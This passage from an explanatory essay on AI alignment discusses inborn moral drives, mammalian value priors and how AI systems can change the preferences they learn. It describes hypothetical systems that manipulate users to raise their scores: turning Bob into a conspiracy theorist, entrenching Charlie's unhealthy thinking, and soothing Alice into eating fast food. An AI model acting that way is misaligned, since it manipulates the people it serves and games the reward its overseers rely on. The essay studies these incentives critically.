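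Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explained in a comment on Miller's essay why heritability could rise with age even if people learn their values. A girl whose genes make her receptive to authoritarian ideas may never hear them during a sheltered childhood. As an adult she will meet more people and read more, so she is more likely to come across ideas that suit her. This is plausible, but the explanation is incomplete for the authority foundation because Byrnes admits he does not know what kind of inborn reward could make authoritarianism appealing.

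Pope also argued that the genome is too small to hold most of what a brain contains. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one bit for each would take nearly 17,000 times as much information, so genes cannot set every connection separately. But as another commenter pointed out, a short computer program can produce a large and orderly output. A readiness to resent cheats might likewise take very little information to specify.

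If people differ genetically in what they find rewarding, as Miller's evidence suggests, the same upbringing will not give them all the same values. This counts against aligning AI to a single set of values for everyone, whether or not Turner and Pope are right about how values form.

### Inborn drives and learned ideas

Byrnes's own theory combines inborn drives with learned ideas. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised in January 2026) divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and produces useless output until experience trains it. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reactions and sends rewards to the learning system. A single learning algorithm can learn chess or Go depending on what earns a reward. Similarly, a human cortex may learn to seek status while a squirrel's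 learns to bury nuts.

The steering system also has its own simple senses. A mouse's brainstem detects a dark shape expanding overhead and makes the mouse run, even if the mouse has never learned what a hawk is.

Byrnes thinks that drives in the steering system underlie people's sense of fairness, loyalty, guilt and disgust. These drives resemble an inborn first draft of morality. However, he does not expect each inborn circuit to match an English word such as "loyalty", so his theory does not particularly support a list of five foundations. He also says nobody yet knows how the brain produces these social drives.

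If Byrnes is right, an AI system could learn everything about human morality without caring about it. He compares such a system to high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer questions about honour and justice but feel no motivation to act on the answers. AI systems that learn the way brains do would have humanlike social drives only if developers figured out how the human drives work and chose to build them in. The warning applies less directly to today's language models, which first learn to imitate human writing and may pick up some humanlike values from it.

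### Starting from values shared by mammals

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) proposed using inborn motives as an AI system's first guess about what people want. They divided human values into those shared by mammals, the effects of human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. An AI system would start with the mammalian part, remain uncertain about the rest, and refine its guess by observing people.

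A better first guess should reduce the number of observations an AI needs. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that knows a pet cat is nutritious but does not recognize that the family loves it. Suppose each observation of someone stroking the cat is three times as likely if the cat is a companion as if it is food. A robot that starts with a 50% probability that the cat is a companion needs three such observations to become at least 95% sure. A robot that starts at 1% needs seven, and it may cook the cat before it has seen that many.

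The primate evidence supports part of this proposal. All mammals care for their young, so an AI system could fairly safely assume that people mind their children's suffering. It would have to learn from observation that people respect a flag or a shrine. But Sarma and Hay also list anger and territoriality among the deeply rooted emotions that guide human behaviour. Their starting point describes what motivates people, and someone would still have to decide which of these motives an AI system should serve. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), a follow-up to their proposal, acknowledges major controversies in the sciences it relies on.

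Sarma and Hay hope that a highly capable AI system could find common ground beneath cultural conflicts. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and another wants Italian food because of the noodles, a Thai restaurant may satisfy both. This works when people want different things for themselves, but it is much less promising when one group considers another's way of life a sacrilege, because the first group objects to what the other does.

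### When an AI system changes what people want

Sarma and Hay propose that an AI system learn people's values by watching them, but the system's actions may also change those values. In Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model of this problem, each action the system takes can change both the world and the person's preferences. The same action can therefore receive different scores, depending on which version of the person's preferences is used to judge it.

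In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes them and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original preferences. The table gives the totals for five rounds, assuming that doing nothing always scores 0.

| Preferences used to judge the actions | Conspiracy theories every round | Doing nothing |
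|---|---|---|
| Bob's preferences at the time | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 |
| His original preferences throughout | 5 × −100 = −500 | 0 |
| His changed preferences throughout | 5 × 100 = 500 | 0 |

If each round is scored by Bob's preferences in that round, showing him conspiracy theories in all n rounds scores 100(n − 2). A system that maximizes this score will convert him whenever there are more than two rounds. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Planning only a round or two ahead would remove the incentive in Bob's case, but they warn that planning over short periods can create other incentives to influence people.

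Judging every action by Bob's original preferences protects him only because he began as a sceptic. The same system would have kept him believing in conspiracy theories if he had started out that way. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In their other example, a therapy chatbot learns what a man named Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

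Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count. They conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many settings.

They also point out that the same numbers can describe a change that seems good. For example, Bob might dislike meeting immigrants at first but enjoy it after he has met some. Many people would call this moral progress, but a formula that uses only Bob's scores would give the same result in both cases.

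Knowing which moral concerns are inborn would not settle which changes to people's values are legitimate. Propaganda that compares minorities to vermin appeals to disgust, which is a strong candidate for being inborn, while concern for distant strangers may depend much more on culture. If a change were legitimate because it brought people closer to their inborn concerns, the propaganda could count as legitimate, and learning to care about strangers might not.

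### Agreed norms instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. The people affected would negotiate those norms. Human professions already work partly this way. A doctor follows medical standards even when a patient would prefer a different prescription, and patients with very different moral views can accept the same standards.

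This approach does not require everyone to share the same foundations. A conservative who values authority and a liberal who does not could agree that an AI assistant must not secretly try to change users' politics. The approach would also forbid the system from converting Bob, even if he would be pleased afterwards.

The proposal gives AI systems a clearer target for now, but people would have to revise the norms as their values changed. The norms could still be unfair if powerful groups dominated the negotiations, and an AI system that influenced public opinion could also influence the negotiations.

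*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that alignment can ever be complete, which would hold even if human values never changed. General-purpose models behave probabilistically, and nobody can list everything they might be used for or produce.

### Does a moving target permit manipulation?

If people's values can legitimately change, a company whose product has changed its users' values can claim that the users have grown. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman named Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, so it eases her worries about her health until she happily eats fast food. Alice ends up satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

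Holding the assistant to Alice's first request would prevent this, but it would also prevent her from changing her mind for good reasons. The talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* argues that alignment should leave room for such changes, because people learn what matters to them as they face new situations.

One compromise is to let an AI system influence people's values only if they would approve of the change both before and after it. This would protect Alice and the sceptical Bob. But it would also stop the system from trying to change the mind of a bigot who wants to stay one, which illustrates why Carroll and colleagues find very cautious rules impractical.

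It may be better to judge a change in someone's values by how it comes about. Alice could agree in advance to let her assistant give her accurate information about food and health, even though she cannot predict what she will conclude from it. She could also refuse to let the assistant calm her fears just to make her easier to please. Her values could then change without the assistant choosing the direction. Developers would find this hard to enforce, because almost any answer can affect what a person wants, and training a system to maximize people's later satisfaction rewards it for making them easier to satisfy.
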